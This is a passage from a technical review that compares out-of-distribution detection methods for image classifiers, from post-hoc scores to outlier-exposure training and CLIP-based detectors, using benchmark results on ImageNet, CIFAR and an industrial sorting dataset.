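so the ranking of images depends almost entirely on how far the top logit stands above the average logit. The saturation disappears, and a lead of 20 counts for more than a lead of 10. They then alter the image itself:

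x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)),

where p_max is the largest softmax probability at temperature T. This moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that makes the network more confident. For small ε, the log-probability rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so the step helps if inliers have larger gradients than outliers, which Liang and colleagues found to be the case. They tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and values of ε up to 0.004. The price is a gradient computation and a second pass through the network for every image.

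The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j).

Large logits give low energy, so an image with high energy is a likely outlier. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the usual justification in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*. If the classifier is read as a model of how probable each image is, the probability of image x is exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is its energy and Z is the same for all images. Images with lower energy are therefore more probable.

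Ordinary classifier training doesn't directly control the energy, because adding the same constant to all the logits of an image shifts its energy but leaves its softmax probabilities and training loss unchanged. Whether energy tracks how common an image is can therefore differ from network to network. The maximum logit score, −f_max, has the same weakness. It is always within log C of the energy, and in OpenOOD v1.5 their AUROCs are within 0.6 points of each other on both groups of ImageNet-1K outliers.

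### A worked example

Suppose a network has four features, h₁ to h₄, and three classes with these logits:

truck = h₁ + h₄

bird = h₂ + ½h₄

airplane = h₃

An outlier with features (1, 1, 1, 4) has logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. The largest softmax probability is 148.4/171.2 = 0.87, and the energy is −log 171.2 = −5.14. Suppose features above 2 are rare in training, so we cap every feature at 2. The features are then (1, 1, 1, 2), the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the energy is −3.41. The table compares this outlier with an ordinary photograph of a truck.

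| | Outlier, features (1, 1, 1, 4) | Truck, features (2, 0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Softmax score | −0.87 | −0.94 |
| Energy | −5.14 | −4.07 |
| Energy after clipping at 2 | −3.41 | −4.07 |

Softmax ranks the outlier as slightly more suspect than the truck. Energy ranks it as less suspect, because one extreme feature inflates two of the outlier's logits. Clipping that feature removes the inflation and restores the right order. Clipping could do harm with other numbers, for instance if the truck had the extreme feature.

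### Clipping and shaping the features

ReAct applies this clipping to a real network. It replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, c), where c is a high percentile of the feature values on training images, and then computes the energy. The idea is that outliers sometimes cause abnormally large activations, which raise the logits and make the image look familiar.

Zhu and colleagues argue that extreme feature values are rare in training, so a classifier learns little about them. When an inlier has such values, its score is erratic, which gives the distribution of inlier scores a long tail. This affects both versions of FPR95, because the tail overlaps the outliers' scores wherever the threshold is.

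BATS takes the typical range of each feature from the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the feature to a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training data. It then clips the feature to the interval from μ − λσ to μ + λσ. For a normally distributed feature, λ = 1 cuts the variance by 48% and lowers the mean by 0.08σ, while λ = 2 cuts the variance by only 8% and barely moves the mean. A smaller λ trims the tail more but also distorts the features that distinguish outliers.

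ASH and SCALE change an image's features according to how concentrated they are. Let s₁ be the sum of all the features and s₂ the sum of the largest ones, for example the top 10%. SCALE multiplies every feature by exp(s₁/s₂). ASH-S, a variant of ASH, uses the same multiplier but also sets the smaller features to zero. Both then compute the energy. An image whose activation is spread over many features has a high s₁/s₂, so its logits grow more and its energy falls further. These methods work if inliers activate many features moderately while outliers activate a few features strongly.

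### Distance from the training features

A different family of scores does not use the logits and instead measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The rationale, according to Yahiaoui and colleagues, is that inliers occupy a limited region of feature space and outliers tend to fall outside it. The methods differ mainly in how they describe that region.

The Mahalanobis score models each class as a normal distribution. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of every class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and the distance from an image with features φ(x) to class c is

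d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The outlier score is the smallest of these distances. The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where inliers vary little. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a second distance d₀(x), computed from the mean and covariance of all training features together:

S(x) = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x).

An oddity unrelated to class, such as unusual lighting, raises both distances, so its effect mostly cancels out. The remaining score compares how badly the image fits its best class with how badly it fits the training data as a whole.

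The ordinary Mahalanobis score works poorly on some networks, and Müller and Hein traced this to the length of the feature vectors. Vectors from a normal distribution in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the length is about 32 and varies by less than 1. The lengths vary far more in a SwinV2-B network, both within and between classes. Some classes have short average vectors, so any image with a short feature vector lies close to them. Many outliers have short vectors and pass as inliers, as do images of a single colour, which barely activate the network.

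To reduce the mismatch between each class's variance and the shared covariance, Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. This cut the average mismatch in SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12, but left it at 0.05 in a vision transformer trained with a different recipe. Before normalisation, a detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images missed 31.3% of NINCO outliers with the second model and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

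Nearest-neighbour detection, or KNN, can follow an irregular region because it assumes no particular shape, but it has to store and search the training features. Its outlier score is the distance from the image's normalised features to those of the k-th closest training image. The bounding-box score of Yahiaoui and colleagues is a compromise. The method divides the training images of each class into clusters, records the range of every monitored quantity in each cluster, and counts how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges. The outlier score is the lowest count among the clusters of the predicted class.

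Lee and Kang use the distances to all the classes. Their VarRatio score is

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x),

where the variance is taken over classes. A typical inlier is close to one class and far from most others, which makes the variance large. An image that is about equally far from everything has a small variance and a high outlier score.

ViM combines the features with the logits. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 ImageNet logits, so at least 1,048 directions in its feature space have no effect on the logits at all. An image can be very unusual in those directions without any logit-based score registering it. ViM finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features and takes r(x), the part of the new image's features outside it. It then treats v(x) = α‖r(x)‖ as the logit of an extra "outlier" class, with α chosen so that v and the top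 logit have the same average on training data. The outlier score is the softmax probability of the extra class,

S(x) = exp(v(x)) / (exp(v(x)) + Σ_j exp(f_j)),

which ranks images in the same order as v(x) + E(x), the residual plus the energy.

### Gains on far and near outliers

OpenOOD v1.5 tested most of these scores on the same networks. The table shows how many percentage points AUROC changes when each score replaces the softmax baseline.

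| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | −5.2 | −2.8 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| Energy | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +4.2 |
| ReAct | −0.9 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| ASH | −12.8 | −12.2 | +2.2 | +10.5 |
| Mahalanobis | −3.8 | −1.0 | −20.6 | −11.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| KNN | +2.6 | +2.2 | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| ViM | +0.7 | +2.8 | −3.9 | +7.5 |

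The far-OOD column for ImageNet-1K is the best evidence for the view. ASH beat the baseline by 10.5 points there with no change to the network, so the baseline was leaving out a good deal of usable information. For near-OOD, ASH gained only 2.2 points, and half the scores in the table were worse than the baseline by a point or more.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work mainly used far-OOD datasets to design and test scores, which may explain part of the difference. But the way the scores work also favours far outliers. Clipping deals with abnormally large activations, and distance scores need features that lie far from those of known classes. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may have neither, because it activates the dog features at ordinary strength and lies close to a known breed. Some researchers think no score on such a classifier can avoid this problem.

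Relative Mahalanobis, the only score in the table with four gains, falls below the baseline on both outlier groups of ImageNet-200. One post-hoc method in the OpenOOD comparison, TempScale, does beat the baseline on all four benchmarks, for both near and far outliers. TempScale is the softmax score with a single temperature fitted to make the classifier's probabilities more accurate. Its gains range from 0.1 to 2.3 points. Every method with a larger gain falls below the baseline in at least one case. ASH loses up to 12.8 points, while ReAct loses only about 1.5.

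The gains can be uneven even within the far-OOD group, as ViM's results show. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) lists its missed-outlier rates at 95% acceptance for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ViM misses 15% of surface textures, compared with 66% for softmax, but it misses 72% of the nature photographs in iNaturalist, compared with 53% for softmax. The features of textures evidently have large components outside the main subspace of the training features, while those of unfamiliar plants and animals mostly don't.

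### Why a score can work on one network and fail on another

Hassan and colleagues also ran the scores on six ImageNet networks. The table shows the share of outliers missed at 95% acceptance, averaged over five far-OOD datasets.

| Network | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 59% | 35% | 26% | 64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65% | 53% | 44% | 32% | 74% |
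| MobileNet-v2 | 71% | 62% | 51% | 41% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 67% | 81% | 59% | 99% | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 67% |
| Swin-B | 61% | 78% | 59% | 99% | 69% |

ASH-S is the best of these five scores on the first three networks, but on EfficientNet-b0 and Swin-B it misses 99% of outliers, more than the 95% that random scores would miss. Its AUROC on Swin-B is 16.5%, so it ranks the inlier as more suspect than the outlier in five out of six pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 83.5%, slightly better than softmax's 81.8%. So Swin-B's features do contain information about these outliers, but a user without outliers to test on couldn't know to reverse the score.

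The activation function is one likely cause. The first three networks use ReLU or a close variant, which sets negative values to zero. Their features are never negative, so s₁/s₂ is at least 1 and measures how widely the activation is spread. EfficientNet-b0 uses SiLU, and ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B use GELU, both of which let some negative values through. If the largest features of an image sum to 5 and all the others to −4, then s₁/s₂ is 0.2, which is a poor measure of spread. ASH-S also sets the smallest features to zero, which is harmless when they are near zero but discards information when they are strongly negative.

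Hassan and colleagues add that inliers and outliers have more similar features under GELU and SiLU than under ReLU. To test this on CIFAR, they trained ResNet-18s with SiLU, GELU or tanh in place of ReLU, and report that the existing scores became unreliable, particularly on CIFAR-100. This is better evidence than a comparison between EfficientNet and DenseNet, which differ in much besides the activation function.

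Normalisation layers are another likely cause. Batch normalisation rescales every image with the same averages, collected during training. An outlier whose raw activations differ from those averages can come out with extreme values, which ReAct clips. Layer normalisation, which ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B use, rescales each image by its own mean and variance, so there may be fewer spikes to clip. The original form of BATS can't run on such a network, because it takes the normal range of each feature from the batch normalisation layers.

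These two causes don't explain all the differences between networks. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both combine GELU with layer normalisation, yet ASH-S misses 54% of outliers on one and 99% on the other. Replacing softmax with energy lowers the missed-outlier rate by 28 points on ConvNeXt-B and raises it by 17 points on Swin-B. Lee and Kang found a similar spread across 11 ImageNet networks, where the AUROC for energy ranged from 52.5% to 90.4%.

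How a network was trained also matters, even when the architecture is the same. Lee and Kang compared two public versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training recipe. The ratio between the variance of the class distances and the smallest distance is about 24 in the first and 1,651 in the second. MahaVar, an earlier 2026 score, uses the formula min_c d_c − α Var_c d_c, and the best value of α is ten times higher for the first version than for the second. Copying a published α from one version to the other would therefore give the wrong balance between the two terms. VarRatio avoids this problem by taking logarithms, which leaves no constant to set.

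Training recipes can have such large effects because the training loss only rewards correct and confident predictions. Two networks can make equally good predictions but differ greatly in feature lengths, distances between classes and overall logit levels, and post-hoc scores depend on those properties. Even early results varied widely between networks. ODIN's best-known result, a missed-outlier rate of 4.3% for CIFAR-10, came from a DenseNet. On a Wide ResNet with the same images, ODIN only cut the rate from 38.9% to 23.4%.

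It may also explain the conflicting results for ASH. Zhang and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 78.5% for ASH on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while Hassan and colleagues report 96.0% for ASH-S on the same architecture. The two groups trained their networks separately and used different outlier sets, and they may have used different variants of ASH.

### The best scores of 2026

DAVIS, a method from Hassan and colleagues, uses information from one step before the feature vector. In most image networks, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, with one value per image region, and the network averages each grid into a single number. Averaging loses the distinction between a feature that responded weakly everywhere and one that responded strongly in one spot. DAVIS replaces the average μ with either μ + γσ, where σ is the standard deviation over the grid, or the grid's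 maximum. It then passes the new features to an existing score such as SCALE or KNN.

DAVIS helps most where the older scores had failed. On EfficientNet-b0, SCALE alone misses 99% of far outliers at 95% acceptance, and SCALE with DAVIS misses 47%. On Swin-B, DAVIS lowers the missed-outlier rate of KNN from 69% to 37%. On ResNet-50, where SCALE already worked well, DAVIS lowers its rate from 24.8% to 22.8%, which the paper reports as a relative reduction of 7.9%. The DAVIS setting γ still depends on the network, and is 0.5 for the older convolutional networks on ImageNet and 2.0 for the newer ones.

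Results on the same ResNet-50 show how much a decade of work on scores has improved the detection of different kinds of outlier. The figures are again the percentage of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

| Score | Five far-OOD datasets | NINCO (near) | SSB-hard (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 65% | 76% | 85% |
| ReAct | 35% | 71% | 79% |
| ASH-S | 26% | 64% | 81% |
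| SCALE | 25% | 61% | 78% |
| DAVIS | 23% | 60% | 78% |

The far-OOD rate has fallen by almost two thirds. On SSB-hard the rate has fallen by only seven points.

Results on CIFAR-100 differ just as much between kinds of outlier. On a DenseNet, Hassan and colleagues found that softmax misses 81% of house numbers and ASH-S only 10%. For photographs of places, softmax misses 83%, ASH-S 86% and DAVIS 80%, and ODIN has the lowest rate in their table at 76%. Their CIFAR averages cover six outlier datasets, including a resized scene collection that Zhang and colleagues excluded from OpenOOD v1.5 because of visible artifacts. Those averages probably overstate how well every recent score works.

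Distance scores have improved on near outliers too, at least for ImageNet. Lee and Kang measured the share of outliers a detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and averaged it over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks. They gave KNN and ViM an advantage by tuning both on the test outliers.

| Score | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
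|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73% | 54% | 79% | 84% |
| Energy | 73% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| KNN | 77% | 44% | 79% | 74% |
| ViM | 73% | 38% | 84% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 64% | 34% | 82% | 69% |
| VarRatio | 60% | 29% | 81% | 69% |

On ImageNet-1K, VarRatio's miss rate for near outliers is 13 percentage points lower than softmax's, a larger gain than the 2023 OpenOOD comparison would have suggested. On CIFAR-100, both of the newest scores do slightly worse than softmax on near outliers, and every score in the comparison misses at least about 78% of them.

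The effect of normalisation is easiest to see on a single network. Zhang and colleagues tested the same public ResNet-50 as Lee and Kang. Averaged over the five ImageNet outlier sets, the original Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 66.7% in the 2023 comparison, and Mahalanobis++ reaches 84.9% in the 2026 one. VarRatio raises that to 88.2%. ASH had already reached 88.7% in 2023, so on this network the newer distance scores have caught up with the older shaping methods but not overtaken them. The distance scores also work on transformers, where ASH fails.

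Neither 2026 paper tests the other's method, and Hassan and colleagues left out Mahalanobis scores because they take so much computation. Averaging each paper's AUROCs over the same five outlier sets gives a rough comparison. DAVIS in its best pairing scores 90.3% on ResNet-50, against 88.2% for VarRatio; the figures are 89.3% and 88.9% on Swin-B, and 86.8% and 88.7% on ConvNeXt-B. The two papers may have used different trained versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and differences of two points in either direction don't show that either method is better.

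Müller and Hein report the lowest near-OOD false positive rate, 18.4% on NINCO, using Mahalanobis++ with a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Their network was a ConvNeXtV2-L, which is much larger and more accurate than ResNet-50, so the low rate isn't due to the score alone. In Lee and Kang's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ ranges from 72.0% on a small MobileNetV3 to 94.5% on a ConvNeXtV2-B. VarRatio improves on it by 1.7 points on average, but three of the weaker networks account for nearly nine tenths of that gain. On the other eight, VarRatio adds less than 0.6 points. Changing the network affects the result far more than choosing between the two best scores.

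Another experiment by Lee and Kang helps show whether the features hold the missing information. They fitted a simple linear rule to the features using some images from an outlier dataset, then tested it on other images from that dataset. On ImageNet-1K the rule missed only 5% of outliers at 95% acceptance, against 42% for VarRatio on the same test images. When they fitted the rule on the other outlier datasets and tested it on one they had left out, it missed 35%. On CIFAR-100 the two figures were 26% and 80%, and the second is worse than the 73% for VarRatio, which uses no outliers.

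The features therefore contain enough information to separate almost any one collection of outliers from ImageNet, as supporters of better scores would expect. But separating textures takes a different direction from separating unfamiliar animals, and the rule may partly be learning how a particular dataset looks. A post-hoc score has to use a direction fixed before any outliers arrive.

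## The case for more training data and larger models

A post-hoc score can only use the features a classifier has learned, and a classifier mainly learns features that separate its own classes. A network trained to tell trucks from birds needs features for wheels and wings, but learning how a pickup differs from other trucks would do little to reduce its training loss. On this view, false positive rates stay high because the network lacks the necessary features, and a better formula can't supply them. The proposed remedy is to show the network outliers during training, or to train it on a far wider range of data than the inliers.

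Lee and Kang's linear rule missed far fewer outliers from datasets it had been fitted on than from new ones. Examples of outliers clearly help, but they help most when later outliers resemble them.

### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss. For a classifier with C classes, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ × E_out[−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′)].

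The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over inliers x with correct class y. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term, averaged over sample outliers x′, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform. With ten classes, the loss for an outlier is 2.30, the lowest possible value, if every class has probability 0.1. It is 4.15 if one class has probability 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The constant λ weights the second term. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, so that classification accuracy barely changed.

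The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit of class c is λ(p_c − 1/C). A training step on an outlier therefore lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above 1/C and raises the logits of those below it. The gradient also updates the earlier layers, so the network can form new features that respond to outliers. At test time the detector is still the softmax baseline, but it runs on a network trained to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images.

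For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, the sample outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. For classifiers of larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, excluding the images in ImageNet-1K. The table shows the false alarm rates at 95% detection that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018, averaged over several outlier datasets.

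| Inliers | Softmax baseline | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The method also worked on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the false alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

Some of the learning generalised. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers, yet it became better at detecting emojis and street-sign letters. Variety in the sample outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUPR was 78.5% when it trained on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with 30 classes, and further classes added almost nothing. A random subset of 50,000 tiny images worked nearly as well as the whole collection. When the datasets were swapped, CIFAR-10's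 ten classes were too few to help a CIFAR-100 classifier much.

The 2018 averages include some easy tests. For CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate with Outlier Exposure is below 1% on each of three kinds of artificial image, two of noise and one of coloured blobs. It is 4.8% on house numbers and 12.2% on textures. The average over all eight datasets is 9.5%, so the rate on the other three (two collections of scenes and CIFAR-100) averages about 19%.

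The training outliers may also have overlapped with the test outliers in content. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but that does not remove other photographs of the same kinds of objects. A CIFAR-10 classifier could train on web photographs of pickups and then be tested on CIFAR-100's pickups. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from the tiny-images collection, so the photographs would also be similar in style.

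### When training and test outliers share no classes

OpenOOD v1.5 prevents that overlap by using separate categories for training and test outliers. The next table shows AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for the softmax baseline and Outlier Exposure, with FPR95 estimated by the same formula as before.

| Inliers, outlier group | Baseline AUROC | Outlier Exposure AUROC | Baseline FPR95 (estimate) | Outlier Exposure FPR95 (estimate) |
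|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 41% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 67% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 71% | 65% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 84.8% | 61% | 57% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 89.0% | 43% | 46% |

On the two CIFAR tests, Outlier Exposure reduces the false positive rate on near-OOD data far more than any post-hoc score in the same comparison. On ImageNet-200, it raises AUROC by 1.5 points for near-OOD data but lowers it by 1.1 points for far-OOD data. ASH reaches 93.9% AUROC on the same far-OOD data without training on outliers.

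Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. For CIFAR, the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, come from different ImageNet categories but have the same image style. This similarity would explain why training outliers improve CIFAR-100 results by 8 points on near-OOD sets but by less than 4 on digits, textures and scenes.

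However, drawing training outliers from a source similar to that of the test outliers doesn't guarantee a large gain. For ImageNet-200, the 800 categories of training outliers and SSB-hard, the larger near-OOD set, both come from the ImageNet collection, yet the near-OOD gain is small. With 200 varied inlier classes, a new category can resemble an inlier class in many ways, and the training outliers may not cover the relevant one.

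Other methods that train on outliers did no better on ImageNet-200. One of them, UDG, had a near-OOD AUROC of 74.3% and classified 68.1% of images correctly, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by only about half a point. Zhang and colleagues knew of no method that trains on outliers and had succeeded on ImageNet-1K, so the strongest results for Outlier Exposure come from small images and few classes.

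### Synthetic outliers

Synthetic outliers would avoid the need to collect real ones. The simplest are inliers with added noise, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

They also tested an earlier method that trains the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but it also raised the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then cut the rate to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the GAN left the rate at about 66%, and real outliers reduced it to 49.0%.

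Later methods create artificial feature vectors instead of images. VOS fits a normal distribution to each class in feature space and samples outliers from its low-probability edges. NPOS doesn't assume a normal distribution and samples around training images that lie far from their neighbours. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, VOS performed almost exactly like the energy score on an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-200, for example, both had a near-OOD AUROC of 82.5%. NPOS reached 94.5% on ImageNet-200's far outliers, slightly above ASH, but only 79.4% on the near ones, almost four points below the softmax baseline.

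These results fit the idea that missing features are the problem. An artificial vector at the edge of the truck cluster combines features that the network already computes. Training on it can tighten the network's boundary around trucks, but the vector contains no new information about what a pickup looks like.

### Altering the inliers

Data augmentation adds variety to the inliers by training the network on cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of each image, all with the original label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes the network rely less on spurious features, such as fine pixel patterns that happen to occur with a class in the training set. An outlier can contain the same pattern, and a network that relies on it will respond as it would to a member of that class.

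AugMix gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, and its benefit depended on the score. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Near, ordinary training | Near, AugMix | Far, ordinary training | Far, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 77.5% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 79.9% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 82.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% |

ASH alone improves near-OOD detection by 2.2 points over softmax, and AugMix alone improves it by 1.5, but together they improve it by 6.1. Training and scoring therefore seem to correct different faults, at least in this case. Still, adding AugMix to ASH lowers the estimated near-OOD FPR95 by only about eight points.

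The gain is also uncertain, because the ImageNet-1K figures rest on one trained network per method. On ImageNet-200, where the figures average three training runs, AugMix improves ASH by only 0.5 points on near-OOD. Other augmentations can make detection worse. PixMix lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 95.7% to 92.2%, and RegMixup lowers ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by three points, even though it makes the classifier more accurate.

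### Detectors that compare images with words

A model trained on a large part of what people photograph might not need sample outliers. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions close together. CLIP can then classify images without further training. For CIFAR-10, one writes "a photo of a truck" and a similar phrase for each of the other nine classes, and CLIP assigns each image to the phrase with the most similar vector.

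Let ℓ_c be the cosine similarity between an image and the phrase for class c. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, applies the softmax baseline to these similarities:

S(x) = −max_c exp(ℓ_c/T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/T).

An image of an apple should match none of the ten phrases much better than the rest, so its largest softmax value should be low and its outlier score high. But MCM only compares the image with the names of inlier classes. NegLabel also compares it with about 10,000 words from WordNet, chosen because they are unlike the inlier names. In its basic form, the outlier score is the share of the softmax total that goes to these negative labels:

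S(x) = Σ_n exp(ℓ_n/T) / (Σ_c exp(ℓ_c/T) + Σ_n exp(ℓ_n/T)),

where n runs over the negative labels. If "apple" is among them, the apple photograph matches it strongly and receives a high score. The method resembles Outlier Exposure with words in place of sample images. A later method, CSP, expands the list with combinations of adjectives and nouns.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) measured these detectors on several OpenOOD benchmarks. The table gives the share of outliers each detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, averaged over all near and far datasets. "Highest similarity" uses −max_c ℓ_c as the outlier score, and Mahalanobis computes its score from CLIP's image features, without text.

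| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-200 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60% | 32% | 19% | 82% |
| Highest similarity | 73% | 46% | 15% | 62% |
| NegLabel | 46% | 29% | 36% | 89% |
| CSP | 42% | 25% | 30% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 87% | 18% | 38% |

The CIFAR columns contain some of the best evidence for wider training. On CIFAR-10, the highest-similarity score has an AUROC of 96.2%, while Outlier Exposure, which trains on CIFAR-10 and sample outliers, averages 95.6% over the same six outlier datasets. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis misses 38% of outliers with CLIP's features, while VarRatio misses about 73% with features from classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. VarRatio improves on softmax by only about 9 points on those classifiers. The choice of score still matters with CLIP, since MCM misses 82% of the same outliers.

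The results on ImageNet-1K are less encouraging. With the near and far datasets weighted equally, Lee and Kang's false positive rates for ordinary ImageNet classifiers are 62% for softmax and 41% for VarRatio. With CLIP, MCM and CSP have almost the same rates, 60% and 42%. CLIP achieves this without training on ImageNet's labels, which is impressive, but a user who already has an ImageNet classifier gains little. CLIP also classifies ImageNet-1K images less accurately, at 67% against 76% for the standard ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis result of 97% is probably weak evidence about CLIP's features, because that detector was fitted on only 1,000 images, about one per class.

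Near outliers account for most of the misses on ImageNet-1K. On an older set of four far-OOD datasets, De la Jara and colleagues found miss rates of 43% for MCM and 26% for NegLabel. If the far datasets in OpenOOD are about as hard as those four, the miss rates on the near datasets must be roughly 85% for MCM and 75% for NegLabel to produce the averages in the table. These estimates are crude, but they agree with an earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which CLIP clearly beat an ImageNet-trained classifier of the same design on far-OOD data but had no consistent advantage on near-OOD data.

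The same comparison included DINOv2, a model that learned from a large collection of images without labels or captions. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv2 detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than the ImageNet-trained network. Two larger transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K detected outliers no better than the ResNet-50, even though they classified about 81% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50. The broader training data therefore seem to matter more than the larger network, although Zhang and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

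Some of this improvement may not be better detection, because CLIP was probably trained on images of apples, pickups and most other things that serve as outliers in these benchmarks, even though they aren't on the list of class names. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) warns that pretrained models may have been trained on similar images, which would inflate their results. This matters a great deal for a detector meant to catch things that nobody has photographed before, but hardly at all for a photo-sorting app, since CLIP will have been trained on images of most of the unfamiliar objects the app encounters.

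### A test on industrial images

ICONIC-444 provides images that CLIP can't have seen. Krumpl and colleagues photographed 3.1 million small objects from 444 classes, from wheat grains to glass shards, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. In the benchmark's four tasks, the inliers are seven classes related to almonds, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, or 324 kinds of food.

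Near outliers are other foods, and far outliers are non-food objects such as stones and cigarette butts. An "extreme" group contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other public datasets. The table shows the share of outliers that five of the 22 post-hoc scores miss when the threshold accepts 95% of inliers. Each figure is an average over the four tasks and two small networks trained on the inliers.

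| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| KNN | 44% | 34% | 19% |
| ViM | 45% | 32% | 16% |
| ASH-S | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Softmax | 69% | 61% | 57% |

In the ICONIC-444 tests, the softmax baseline accepts more than half of the ordinary photographs as almonds, wheat or other foods, although they look nothing like the inliers, which are objects on a plain blue background. The networks classified 93% to 96% of the inliers correctly, so they were not badly trained. GRAM, which checks whether features in all the layers occur in their usual combinations, rejects almost all of these photographs. But on ImageNet-1K, GRAM's near-OOD AUROC is 61.7%, far below the softmax baseline's, though the ICONIC-444 tests used a modified version of GRAM.

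Even GRAM makes errors that a person would not. On the almond task, it misses 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a food processor can't afford to throw away 5% of good product. If GRAM has to accept 99% of inliers, it misses 55% of near outliers and 37% of far ones.

Krumpl and colleagues tested larger pretrained models and found that all had high miss rates and no clear advantage over the small networks, especially on near and far outliers. The models were ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers, most of them pretrained on larger versions of ImageNet, and CLIP with MCM and two related detectors. CLIP has about 150 million parameters and takes 13 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 million and 2.4 milliseconds for ResNet-18.

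One likely reason is that captions on the web rarely distinguish one variety of wheat from another. CLIP may therefore place its phrases for the 12 varieties close together, and the phrase for rye not much further away. Training on broad data seems to help when that data covers the outliers well, which it does not do for falling grains.

### Why the best detector changes with the inliers

De la Jara and colleagues ran seven CLIP detectors on 17 inlier datasets, including satellite images, bird species, sketches and paintings. Each detector missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case miss rate, 89% on CIFAR-100.

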